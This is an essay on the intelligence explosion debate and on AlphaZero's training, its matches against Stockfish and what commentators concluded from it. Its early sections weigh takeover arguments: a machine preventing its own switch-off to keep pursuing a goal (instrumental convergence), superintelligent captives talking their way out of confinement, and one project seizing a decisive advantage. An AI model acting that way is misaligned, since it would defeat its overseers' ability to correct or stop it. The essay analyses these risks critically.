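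Another reason is bottlenecks. If a computer program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, making the rest instantaneous makes the program only ten times faster. AI research also depends on slow processes, such as building factories and generating electricity. Chips face physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad used these points against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is probably the best-known defence of a fast explosion. Bostrom took the growth of intelligence to equal the effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of doing so. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, we get the second row of the table. Bostrom suggested that the difficulty might fall as intelligence rises, which gives the third row. In his example,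 intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He supported this by assuming that machines had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. The history of chips contradicts that assumption, because the effort rose enormously.

Thorstad also found little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

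His argument about measurement is less convincing. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he seems right to doubt that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But he also cited a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above, a hundred times as much. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in how much it outscores a fixed opponent. This reply doesn't obviously work for weather forecasting, where the survey found the same pattern.

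### What defenders reply

Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, because the number and quality of researchers may grow faster than the problems get harder. For chips, Thorstad gives an eighteenfold fall in research productivity from 1971 to 2014. There were about 21 doublings in that period, so each took about 14% more research than the one before. If machines did the research, and doubling the computing power doubled the amount of research they did, each doubling would take only about 57% as long as the last. Progress would accelerate even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

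This argument assumes that twice the computing power yields twice the research. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks are reasons to doubt that. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) developed a mathematical model of the conditions for strong growth. A commenter on their online post objected, similarly, that copies of one AI bring no new ideas or training, so two copies are worth less than two different researchers. The reply was to imagine copying one talented researcher, Ava. Her copies would start out the same, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that hired more people instead would have to hire less and less able ones. The commenter thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both have a point, and whether copies are worth less than different researchers probably depends on how many copies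 there are.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also distinguished a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they considered much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This is a good reply to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence, since it is less extraordinary to claim a smaller burst of progress. Thorstad also allowed that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes that matter for safety.

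The weak version looks more plausible than the strong one, but argument alone won't show how fast progress would be. People have looked for evidence in AlphaGo Zero's improvement at Go over three days, and more recently in measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### From being surpassed to losing control

Even if machines become much more intelligent than people, it takes a further argument to show that humans would lose their position of control. The best-known one is the comparison with gorillas that Campanella used, which Envisioning's *Gorilla Problem* credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with popularizing. In Russell's version, intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans are going to build machines with superhuman intelligence. Humans will then have to keep power forever over things more powerful than themselves.

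The comparison leaves out goals. Humans harm gorillas mostly because they want things that gorillas need, such as land. A machine with no goals, or only the goals people have, might be far more intelligent than humans and still leave them in charge. Russell therefore added a claim about goals. He expected people to give machines fixed objectives and to specify them badly, like people in stories who use a genie's third wish to undo the first two. A machine told to eliminate traffic deaths might keep everyone at home. It could do this without being conscious or developing a will of its own, if it were very good at pursuing its objective.

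Bostrom's argument uses two general claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis, as Sauchelli describes it in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. A machine built to prove theorems can't prove any after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody gave it survival as a goal.

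One objection to the orthogonality thesis, which Thorstad mentions, is that greater general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning. That would help only if the machines also cared about acting morally, and a machine could work out what is right without caring about it. But neither thesis shows that a particular machine will have harmful goals. Its goals depend on how people build and train it.

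Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His famous sentence of 1965 calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations often leave out. Vinge thought this too hopeful. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, and expected that the captives would eventually talk their way out.

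The argument also assumes that greater intelligence would bring power. But the most intelligent people rarely govern countries, and a machine with no money, weapons or access to other computers would have to get them from someone. Bostrom argued that if one project went from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or months, it could gain a decisive advantage before anyone reacted, and its machine could end up making the decisions for the whole world. Thorstad replied that slower growth would give rival projects time to catch up and everyone else time to respond, so doubts about the explosion also apply to this route to losing control.

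Machines might threaten humanity even without an intelligence explosion. Sauchelli points out that machines short of superintelligence might also endanger humanity's existence, if they were intelligent enough and had harmful goals. Russell doubts that there will be any single moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence", because machine abilities are so uneven. A search engine, for example, remembers very well but cannot plan, while the opposite is true of a chess program. He thinks people could lose control to machines that improved slowly, if the machines had the wrong objectives and people kept giving them more to do.

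## 2016–2018: How AlphaZero learned chess and what it beat

While philosophers argued about machines that would design better machines, DeepMind was building programs that got better at board games by playing against themselves. Engineers wrote the learning method, which stayed the same throughout training. Only the numbers inside a neural network changed, so the programs did not redesign themselves.

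### From Go to chess

AlphaGo, the program that made DeepMind famous, played Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in Seoul. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), Go programs had been stuck at about the level of a strong amateur for years, and experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

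AlphaGo owed part of its strength to people, because DeepMind had trained it on the moves of human experts as well as through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan) reported that it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee, so human games were unnecessary. It is less clear whether they had held AlphaGo back, since DeepMind had also redesigned the network and the search. DeepMind (2017) wrote that the program had accumulated "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days, though it had to rediscover whatever it needed without access to that knowledge.

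AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so DeepMind could make eight training positions out of one. Go games also end in a win or a loss, so AlphaGo Zero's network could estimate just the chance of winning. In chess, pawns only move forward and many games are drawn. AlphaZero was therefore trained without rotated or reflected positions, and its network estimated the expected result, including draws (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

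"AlphaZero" refers to both a general training algorithm and the programs it produces. DeepMind used the algorithm to train a separate network for each game, starting from random numbers each time. Each network can play only the game it was trained on, so the chess network cannot play shogi.

AlphaZero started with almost no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Its designers also matched the network to the grid of the board, gave it the approximate number of legal moves in a position, and scored very long chess games as draws. They reused search settings they had tuned for Go.

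Programs had taught themselves chess before AlphaZero, but none had become the best. Silver and colleagues mention Meep, which started with random weights, trained by self-play, and then beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Matthew Lai, who later joined the AlphaZero team, wrote Giraffe for his master's thesis in 2015. It played at about the level of an international master. Unlike AlphaZero, both programs used alpha-beta search and relied on board features that people had chosen, such as which pieces attack which squares.

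### How the search improves on a guess

AlphaZero's neural network is a very long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a chess position as input, coded as 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. One grid marks the player's own knights, for example, and others record the preceding positions. The network has two outputs:

- **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, that estimates which move a search would choose.
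- **v** is a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that estimates the result. A value of 0.2 corresponds to an expected score of 0.6 points.

AlphaZero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which works better than just playing the move with the highest probability. Each trial follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network then supplies p and v for that position, and the search includes v in the average result of every move along the line, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. The method is called Monte Carlo because older versions finished each trial with random moves.

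At every step the search has to decide which move to try next. It picks the one with the highest value of

Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, n is the number of trials it has had, and N is the number of trials all the moves have had together. The constant k sets how much the search explores. Suppose there are two moves, k is 1 and the search has made 16 trials, so that √N is 4:

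| Move | Q | P | n | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.75 | 14 | 0.75 × 4/15 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 × 4/3 ≈ 0.33 | 0.53 |

The next trial goes to B because the search has hardly tried it, even though A has the better average and the network rates A higher. If the trial returns −0.1, B's average drops to 0.10 and its total to about 0.36, so the search returns to A. If it returns +0.5, B's average rises to 0.30 and B gets the following trial too. A move that the network underrated can therefore end up with most of the trials if its results are good.

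During training, AlphaZero ran 800 trials for every move. If three legal moves received 560, 160 and 80 of them, their shares would give the probabilities π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). These are usually better than p because they take the trials into account. AlphaZero could choose its moves in training games at random in these proportions, which kept the games varied, but in matches it played the move with the most trials.

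Averaging may also suit a neural network better than minimax does. A network occasionally misjudges a position badly. Minimax selects the highest or lowest evaluation at each step, so a single large error can determine the choice of move, whereas an average over thousands of positions dilutes it. Silver and colleagues suggested this as a reason why AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and Monte Carlo search worked, when earlier chess programs with Monte Carlo search had been much weaker than those with alpha-beta.

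AlphaZero's search was far more selective than Stockfish's. In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Silver and colleagues called this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", and it does resemble Shannon's type B. But it was human-like only in comparison with Stockfish. AlphaZero still examined nearly five million positions a minute, whereas a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, according to *AlphaZero*, a post on DeepMind's website (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

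### The training loop

The search makes the network's guesses better, and training puts the improvement back into the network:

1. The program plays both sides of a game, searches before each move, and stores every position with its π.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.
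3. The training procedure takes 4,096 stored positions and adjusts the parameters slightly, so that v moves towards z and p towards π.
4. The following games use the adjusted network.

After enough rounds, the network can suggest many moves without searching that earlier took 800 trials to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds still better moves, which the network then learns. All the information about who is winning comes from the results of finished games. The network presumably learned first to judge positions just before checkmate, then positions that lead to those, and so on back towards the opening.

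A single number, the loss, measures how far the network is from its two targets, and training tries to make it small:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Take a position in which the player to move went on to win, so z = 1, while the network had estimated v = 0.2. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Suppose that the search gave π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) as above, and the network had guessed p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With natural logarithms, the second term is

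−(0.7 × log 0.5 + 0.2 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.49 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.89

The two terms add up to about 1.53. Training could not bring this to zero, because π spreads its probability over three moves, and the second term would still be about 0.80 even if p matched π exactly. In this example the network's move probabilities are nearly right, and its main error is its estimate of the result.

The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, θ, multiplied by a small constant, c. It discourages very large parameters, which tend to fit chance features of particular games.

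DeepMind repeated the adjustment 700,000 times for each of the three games. The training used no human games, and AlphaZero did not change the training procedure.

### Two matches against Stockfish

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish in two main matches, which people often mix up. A preprint reported the first in December 2017. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported the second in *Science* a year later.

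| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Lead in Elo points | about 100 | about 52 |

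The last row comes from solving the Elo formula for the rating difference, d = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)), where E is AlphaZero's share of the points. In the first match AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100, 28 from wins and 36 from draws, so E is 0.64 and d is 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100. In the second it scored 574.5 points out of 1,000, which gives a difference of about 52.

AlphaZero won 155 games in the second match and lost 6, but its lead was only 52 points because 84% of the games were draws. It won 96% of the decisive games, which indicates that it was the stronger program. The score is a better measure of how much stronger it was, and by that measure Stockfish was not far behind.

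The unbeaten record in the first match also depended on the starting position. DeepMind played twelve more 100-game matches, with each match starting from a different opening popular with humans. AlphaZero won 290 of these games, drew 886 and lost 24, a lead of about 78 Elo points.

Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 100 points to 52. If the games were independent, the margin of error was roughly 33 points in the first match and 8 in the second. Longer games may have produced more draws, since both programs make fewer mistakes with more time. But Silver and colleagues had found in 2017 that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did, which should have widened the gap. So Stockfish's better conditions in the second match probably explain a good part of the fall.

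AlphaZero also won its matches at shogi and Go. It beat the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses in 2017, and won 91.2% of their games in 2018. At Go, it won 60 of 100 games against AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and 61% in 2018.

### What critics said about the first match

Tord Romstad, one of the original authors of Stockfish, did not think the result of the first match meant much. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed his comments in full. Romstad had four complaints about the way DeepMind had set up Stockfish:

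- A fixed minute per move made its time management useless. Its developers had put a lot of work into making it recognize critical moments and think longer about them.
- The version was a year old.
- It ran with far more threads than anyone had properly tested.
- Its hash table was much too small for that number of threads.

A chess engine stores positions it has already evaluated in a hash table, so that it can reuse the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. A contributor to *Alpha Zero*, a thread on the Open Chess forum, estimated that 1 GB would hold about 128 million positions. Even if Stockfish stored only a tenth of the positions it searched, the table would be full after about a third of each minute. The contributor still guessed that the shortage of memory accounted for only part of AlphaZero's lead.

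The second match addressed most of these complaints. Both programs played under a normal time limit, so Stockfish could decide how long to spend on each move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish ran with the settings it had used in the final of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading tournament for chess programs. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* adds that Stockfish had 32 GB for its hash table and access to endgame tables, which list the perfect move for every position with few pieces. AlphaZero also won separate matches by a large margin against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book. chess24 called the new matches much more rigorous.

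The complaint about hardware was harder to answer. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said in 2017 that AlphaZero was "basically using the Google super computer" while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. He was wrong about both. AlphaZero needed thousands of processors to learn, but it played on a single machine with four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks. Stockfish ran on 64 threads, which few laptops could do. Still, the hardware was unequal in the second match too, because both programs had 44 ordinary cores but AlphaZero also had four TPUs.

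There may be no way to make the hardware equal. Stockfish could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero would have been very slow without them. One could compare price or electricity instead, but the two papers do neither. The best reply to the objection about hardware is another experiment from 2018, in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. This suggests that it would also have won on a machine a tenth as fast. Romstad said the match compared "apples to orangutans", but he also thought this was the most exciting thing about it, since people had now built two completely different programs that both played superhuman chess.

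The age of the opponent remained a problem. The Stockfish version in the 1,000-game match had won its title in 2016, and the newest version AlphaZero faced was almost a year old when the *Science* paper came out. By then Stockfish 10 was available. Figures that the Stockfish team published in January 2020 imply that version 10 was about 100 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero, which is more than AlphaZero's lead of 52. Elo leads against different opponents don't add up exactly, so this does not prove that Stockfish 10 would have won. Nobody could find out, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero or entered it in a public tournament.

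### Four hours in proportion

AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish after four hours of training, a widely repeated result that DeepMind measured in games at one second per move. The version that played the match had trained for nine hours, although many reports said four.

More importantly, 5,000 TPUs were generating games during those hours, while others trained the network. According to the preprint's table of training statistics, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or more than 1,300 every second. At that rate, it had played nearly 20 million by the time it overtook Stockfish. A single TPU would have needed about five years to generate all 44 million games, so Romstad had reason to call the four-hour figure "highly misleading".

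Someone who plays ten games of chess a day for seventy years plays about 255,000 games. AlphaZero played about 170 times that many in training, and had played more than 75 times that many when it passed Stockfish. A gifted teenager can become a grandmaster after tens of thousands of games.

This comparison is a little unfair to AlphaZero. The teenager has books and teachers that draw on several centuries of other people's games, while AlphaZero had to work out for itself that a queen is worth more than a pawn. But the teenager also spends part of the day learning other things at school, and AlphaZero trained only on chess.

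For practical purposes, training time may matter more than the number of games. If a company's program can play 44 million games in a working day, it makes little difference to competitors that a person would have needed fewer. The method depends on a perfect simulator, though. A computer can play a whole game of chess in seconds and determine the winner with certainty, but it can't run 44 million drug trials overnight.

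### AlphaZero beat a program, not a person

The two papers report no match between AlphaZero and a human. Their claim that its chess is superhuman rests on the strength of its opponent, which is reasonable because engines had overtaken the best human players more than ten years earlier. In 2014 Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, lost a handicap match to Stockfish 5, which played without its opening book and endgame tables. He had help from an older engine in the first two games and an extra pawn in the other two, and lost each pair 1½–½. When Doggers asked leading grandmasters about AlphaZero, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said he "wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish".

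When AlphaZero overtook another machine at chess, by 50 to 100 rating points, both were already far stronger than any human. Humans had lost first place at least ten years before December 2017, so AlphaZero did not take it from them. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo overtook the best human players.

AlphaZero made news for how it had learned and how it played. During training it discovered the openings that humans play most often, without having seen them. In several games it gave up pieces for advantages that appeared only much later. In one game printed in the preprint, AlphaZero was already a pawn down when, on move 19, it moved a rook to the centre and let Black's king capture a knight. A few moves later it put its queen in the corner of the board. It regained the material only on move 39, by winning a rook, and went on to win the game.

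Such play is hard to assess for a program that mainly counts material. Vachier-Lagrave noticed that Stockfish often evaluated its position as fine for about 20 moves while AlphaZero was already winning. In DeepMind's 2018 post, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler said that traditional engines "can drift" in positions without a solution they can calculate, and that AlphaZero was at its best in those positions. Sadler also chose the 20 games against Stockfish that DeepMind offered as the best, so they probably show AlphaZero at its most spectacular. Most of its games against Stockfish were draws.

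### What came afterwards

In 2019 DeepMind presented MuZero, which plans without being given the rules. It looks ahead in much the same way as AlphaZero, but it uses a model it has learned instead of a simulator that works out the board after each move. The model predicts only what MuZero needs for planning, such as which moves are promising and who is likely to win. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go very well, and the same method also worked for Atari video games, whose rules nobody had written down in a form that a search could use.

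Meanwhile, outsiders repeated AlphaZero's method. In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned from games played on volunteers' computers. Romstad had suggested that such a project might work. In its first TCEC season, Leela won one game out of 28, and only because its opponent crashed. A year later, in May 2019, it beat the then-current version of Stockfish 53½–46½ in the final.

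That result is in some ways better evidence than DeepMind's own matches, because the organizers of a public tournament set the conditions and Stockfish's developers could enter their latest version. Leela ran on graphics processors that Stockfish couldn't use, so the argument about hardware continued. But after 2019 it was hard to argue that AlphaZero had won only because Stockfish had a small hash table.

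Stockfish's developers then adopted part of the idea. In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced that the engine would use a small neural network to judge positions, a technique that came from shogi programmers. A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its last result instead of recalculating everything, which makes the network fast enough for ordinary processors. In a test of 60,000 games, the new version was 93 Elo points stronger than the old one.

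Unlike AlphaZero's developers, Stockfish's developers trained their network on evaluations that a search of moderate depth had produced for millions of positions, so it started with much of what earlier engines could already do. Stockfish still used its handcrafted formula, a distant descendant of Shannon's, for certain positions until the team removed it in version 16.1.

Stockfish is now the strongest engine in most public competitions. It has won every TCEC final since the middle of 2020, most recently in April 2026, when it beat a newer engine, Reckless, 59–41 and Leela finished third. In the TCEC Cup final in November 2026, Stockfish narrowly beat Leela, 12½–11½. The order can also depend on the conditions. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list*, a private ranking based on fast games, still had Leela slightly ahead in January 2026, though one such list is weak evidence against years of tournament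 results.

The Stockfish team released version 19 in September 2026 and reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. They trained the new network on hundreds of billions of positions, after a strong Leela network had rescored them all. Today's best chess engine therefore gets its evaluation partly from a descendant of AlphaZero, but it still searches with alpha-beta. In 2017 Silver and colleagues questioned the common belief that alpha-beta was the better search for chess, and they were right that a different search could win. But the part of AlphaZero that other engines have adopted most widely is its learned evaluation, which works very well with alpha-beta.

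## 2017–2024: What people concluded from AlphaZero

People soon drew conclusions from DeepMind's board-game results that went far beyond games. Some writers concluded that human reason was losing its place as the best means of understanding the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the Go program AlphaGo Zero made an intelligence explosion more likely. Critics of both conclusions replied that being very good at a game is different from being intelligent in general.

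### Has human reason lost its primacy?

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher twice used AlphaZero as a leading example, first in *The Metamorphosis* (The Atlantic, 2019). They wrote that the program ignored centuries of human chess strategy and became the best player in the world in less than a day. It played moves that were counterintuitive or simply wrong by the standards of people and older programs. They called this the "AlphaZero Paradox" and asked, "What was the reality it explored?" They compared AI to the oracle of Delphi, which left people to work out what its messages meant.

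By 2021 they were more confident, writing in The Wall Street Journal that AI was beginning to perceive aspects of the world faster than humans do, and sometimes in ways humans don't understand. Their evidence was AlphaZero, the antibiotic halicin and the language model GPT-3. They concluded that AI can uncover "previously imperceptible but potentially vital aspects of reality".

For AlphaZero, the reasoning seems to go like this:

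1. AlphaZero found strong moves that humans had missed.
2. So it found out things about chess that humans did not know.
3. So it perceives parts of reality that humans cannot.

The second step is fine. The third changes two things at once, because "had missed" becomes "cannot perceive" and "chess" becomes "reality".

If a computer multiplies two twenty-digit numbers, probably no human has seen the product before, but nobody would say that the computer had perceived something humans can't. The product follows from rules that people already had, and anyone with enough time could have worked it out on paper. Chess is similar, except that the working out takes far longer. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, both players see the whole board, and the end of the game gives an exact score. The reality that AlphaZero explored was therefore the set of positions that can arise under the rules of chess.

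People can also follow most of AlphaZero's discoveries once they have seen them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, wrote that experts understand most of its moves well enough to explain why each is a serious candidate. Many of the odd moves make sense after playing out a few variations. Their example of a move beyond human comprehension came from an endgame table, which is an exhaustive list that nobody thinks perceives anything. Failing to understand a move is therefore poor evidence that a superior mind chose it.

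Some of the strangeness of AlphaZero's play has ordinary causes. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of the concepts AlphaZero uses, points out that humans play against other humans and often make practical choices, while AlphaZero looks for the best move. A grandmaster who is short of time may avoid a sound position that is very hard to defend, but AlphaZero has less reason to avoid it because it can calculate more. It also never learned the rules of thumb that lead human players to dismiss certain opening moves. The study concludes that people can't acquire AlphaZero's computing capacity but can learn some of its new ideas, which means that those ideas are not beyond human perception.

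Halicin is a better example, because nobody knows the rules of biology the way everyone can know the rules of chess. But Kissinger and his co-authors quoted the MIT researchers as saying that the discovery would have been "prohibitively expensive" without AI, and then added, "in other words, impossible". A search that costs too much is still possible with more money, and it need not involve anything hidden from people. People also had to test the compound on real bacteria before anyone knew it worked. GPT-3 is also an odd example, because it learned from text that people had written.

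The three men had been more careful in 2019. In The Atlantic, they wrote that "the word *intelligence* does not adequately explain what is occurring". They said that AI performs well-specified tasks and has no intentions of its own or ability to reflect on itself. On that description, AlphaZero is a new instrument, a bit like a telescope. People have used telescopes for four centuries to see what they otherwise couldn't, without concluding that reason had lost its primacy. The comparison isn't perfect, since AlphaZero supplies a decision and a telescope only supplies observations. Kissinger and his co-authors noticed this difference, and thought AI was revolutionary because people were handing over more and more of their judgment to machines.

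"Primacy" is also ambiguous. It could mean that human reasoning produces the best answers, or that humans have the final say on which answers to accept. Chess programs were finding better moves than humans more than ten years before AlphaZero. But people still judge whether a program plays well, which they can do because the rules determine who has won. The comparison with Delphi fails here because a bad chess program loses, while the oracle's messages were often so vague that no outcome could refute them.

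### Answers without insight

In a New York Times essay in December 2018, the mathematician Steven Strogatz wrote that AlphaZero played as if it had insight, and he was frustrated that it couldn't explain what it had understood. He imagined a distant successor, which he called AlphaInfinity, that would solve problems in mathematics and science. People could check its results against experiments, but they would not know why it was right. He expected such machines to add to human insight for a while and then leave people as spectators.

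Strogatz feared that it would become normal for people to be able to check an answer without being able to explain it, and that they might stop minding. That would reduce the worth of human achievement in science, since much of the point of science is to understand things. People already find themselves in this position fairly often. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. The objections to Kissinger's argument don't affect Strogatz's worry, because it doesn't depend on the machine perceiving anything hidden.

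AlphaZero is weak evidence that machines will make decisions people can't understand. It can't explain its moves because nobody built it to use language, and grandmasters have worked out many of the explanations themselves. A language model can offer an explanation, though it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Has originality become the mark of a computer?

Other writers were more concerned with creativity. The Ringer asked whether any kind of achievement would remain distinctly human if AlphaZero showed that creativity was not. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) wrote that tournament judges often suspect chess players who make exceptionally creative moves of using a computer. In chess, he concluded, people already consider creativity "the trademark of computers rather than humans". He saw this as an early warning for policing,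 medicine and banking.

Judges suspect cheating when a move is both unusual and very good. Beginners play unusual moves all the time, and nobody accuses them of cheating. So the suspicion shows that computers find strong, unexpected moves more often than people do, which has as much to do with strength as with originality.

Still, if being creative means producing something new and good, AlphaZero was creative at chess and AlphaGo was creative at Go. Lyre's *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) describes the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which went against very old Go wisdom and soon proved crucial to its win. According to CleanTechnica (2024), Harari wrote about AlphaGo again in The Guardian in 2024, saying that its unexpected play in 2016 first revealed the dangers of AI.

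However, a surprising move isn't always new. Lyre also describes an earlier DeepMind program that played the Atari game Breakout, in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. The program learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball removed many bricks. The developers hadn't known this trick, but many Atari players had.

These cases are evidence against the idea that only humans can create, so they threaten human distinctiveness, but they don't show a machine choosing what to create. A chess player who is tired of winning may compose a chess problem or take up the piano instead. AlphaZero couldn't, because its training gave it only the aim of getting good results in one game.

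Harari's larger concern was work and political power. He feared that by 2050 there might be a "useless class" of people without economic value. He expected AI to obey its owners, which would let a small elite dominate everyone else. Most people would then lose control to other people rather than to AI. How well chess predicts AI's effect on other work depends on how closely that work resembles chess, and police work, for example, has no rules that determine who has won.

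### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

Starting in 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated "foom", a fast and local rise in an AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition, in which "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around. Hanson also believed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected many firms to share in the growth by trading knowledge and specialized parts, so no single system would overtake the rest of the world.

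In October 2017, Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's new program was evidence for his side. He had three reasons:

- **Human knowledge turned out to be unnecessary.** AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better than its predecessors. On Hanson's view, Yudkowsky said, accumulated knowledge of this kind should protect the world from rapid gains by a single AI.
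- **The design was simple.** It used one neural network with no handcrafted features. One laboratory had pulled far ahead without needing parts from a whole market of suppliers.
- **Progress was fast.** Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human. People had improved and simplified the design, and the program had not redesigned itself.

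The last point is the most relevant to Good's argument, in which growth becomes explosive because machines design better machines. Yudkowsky concluded that something resembling foom could happen even if machines did not design their successors. He admitted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI.

The comparison between three days and centuries, like AlphaZero's four hours of chess, is less impressive if one counts games. According to Lyre, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days. DeepMind's paper said that humans had built their knowledge of Go from "millions of games", which is probably far too low. If that figure were roughly right, the program would have needed about as much experience as humanity did, but got through it much faster. Such speed is still worrying, but it depends on having a simulator.

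An explosion also requires progress to continue, and preferably to speed up. AlphaZero's progress during training seems to have slowed instead, at least in the part of chess that researchers have traced most closely. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that the program learned the basic values of the pieces between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. It learned recognizable openings between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, then refined them slowly over hundreds of thousands more. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who was talking about what happens when people improve the method, but it does mean that one shouldn't picture self-play itself as a small intelligence explosion.

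### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that AI had often made fast progress in narrow areas. He doubted that one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool, of which computer science already had many. Programs sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a standard way of predicting one quantity from others, outperforms people at many predictions. Yet such tools had not brought human-level AI close. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that managing the complexity is the hard part. He had estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might be centuries away.

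A single impressive result need not change someone's mind much. A large earthquake is slight evidence that earthquakes are becoming more severe, but every quiet month before it was slight evidence that they were not. However, Hanson could have given the same reply about the next tool, and the one after that, so it matters what either man would have accepted as evidence against his own view.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. He would pay particular attention to evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates. AlphaGo Zero looks quite like a lumpy innovation, so Hanson had to rely on the fact that it was good at only one thing. He also held that the best evidence on whether broad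 ability requires complexity would be how complex broad systems are. By that standard, a very capable, broad system with a simple design would count against his view.

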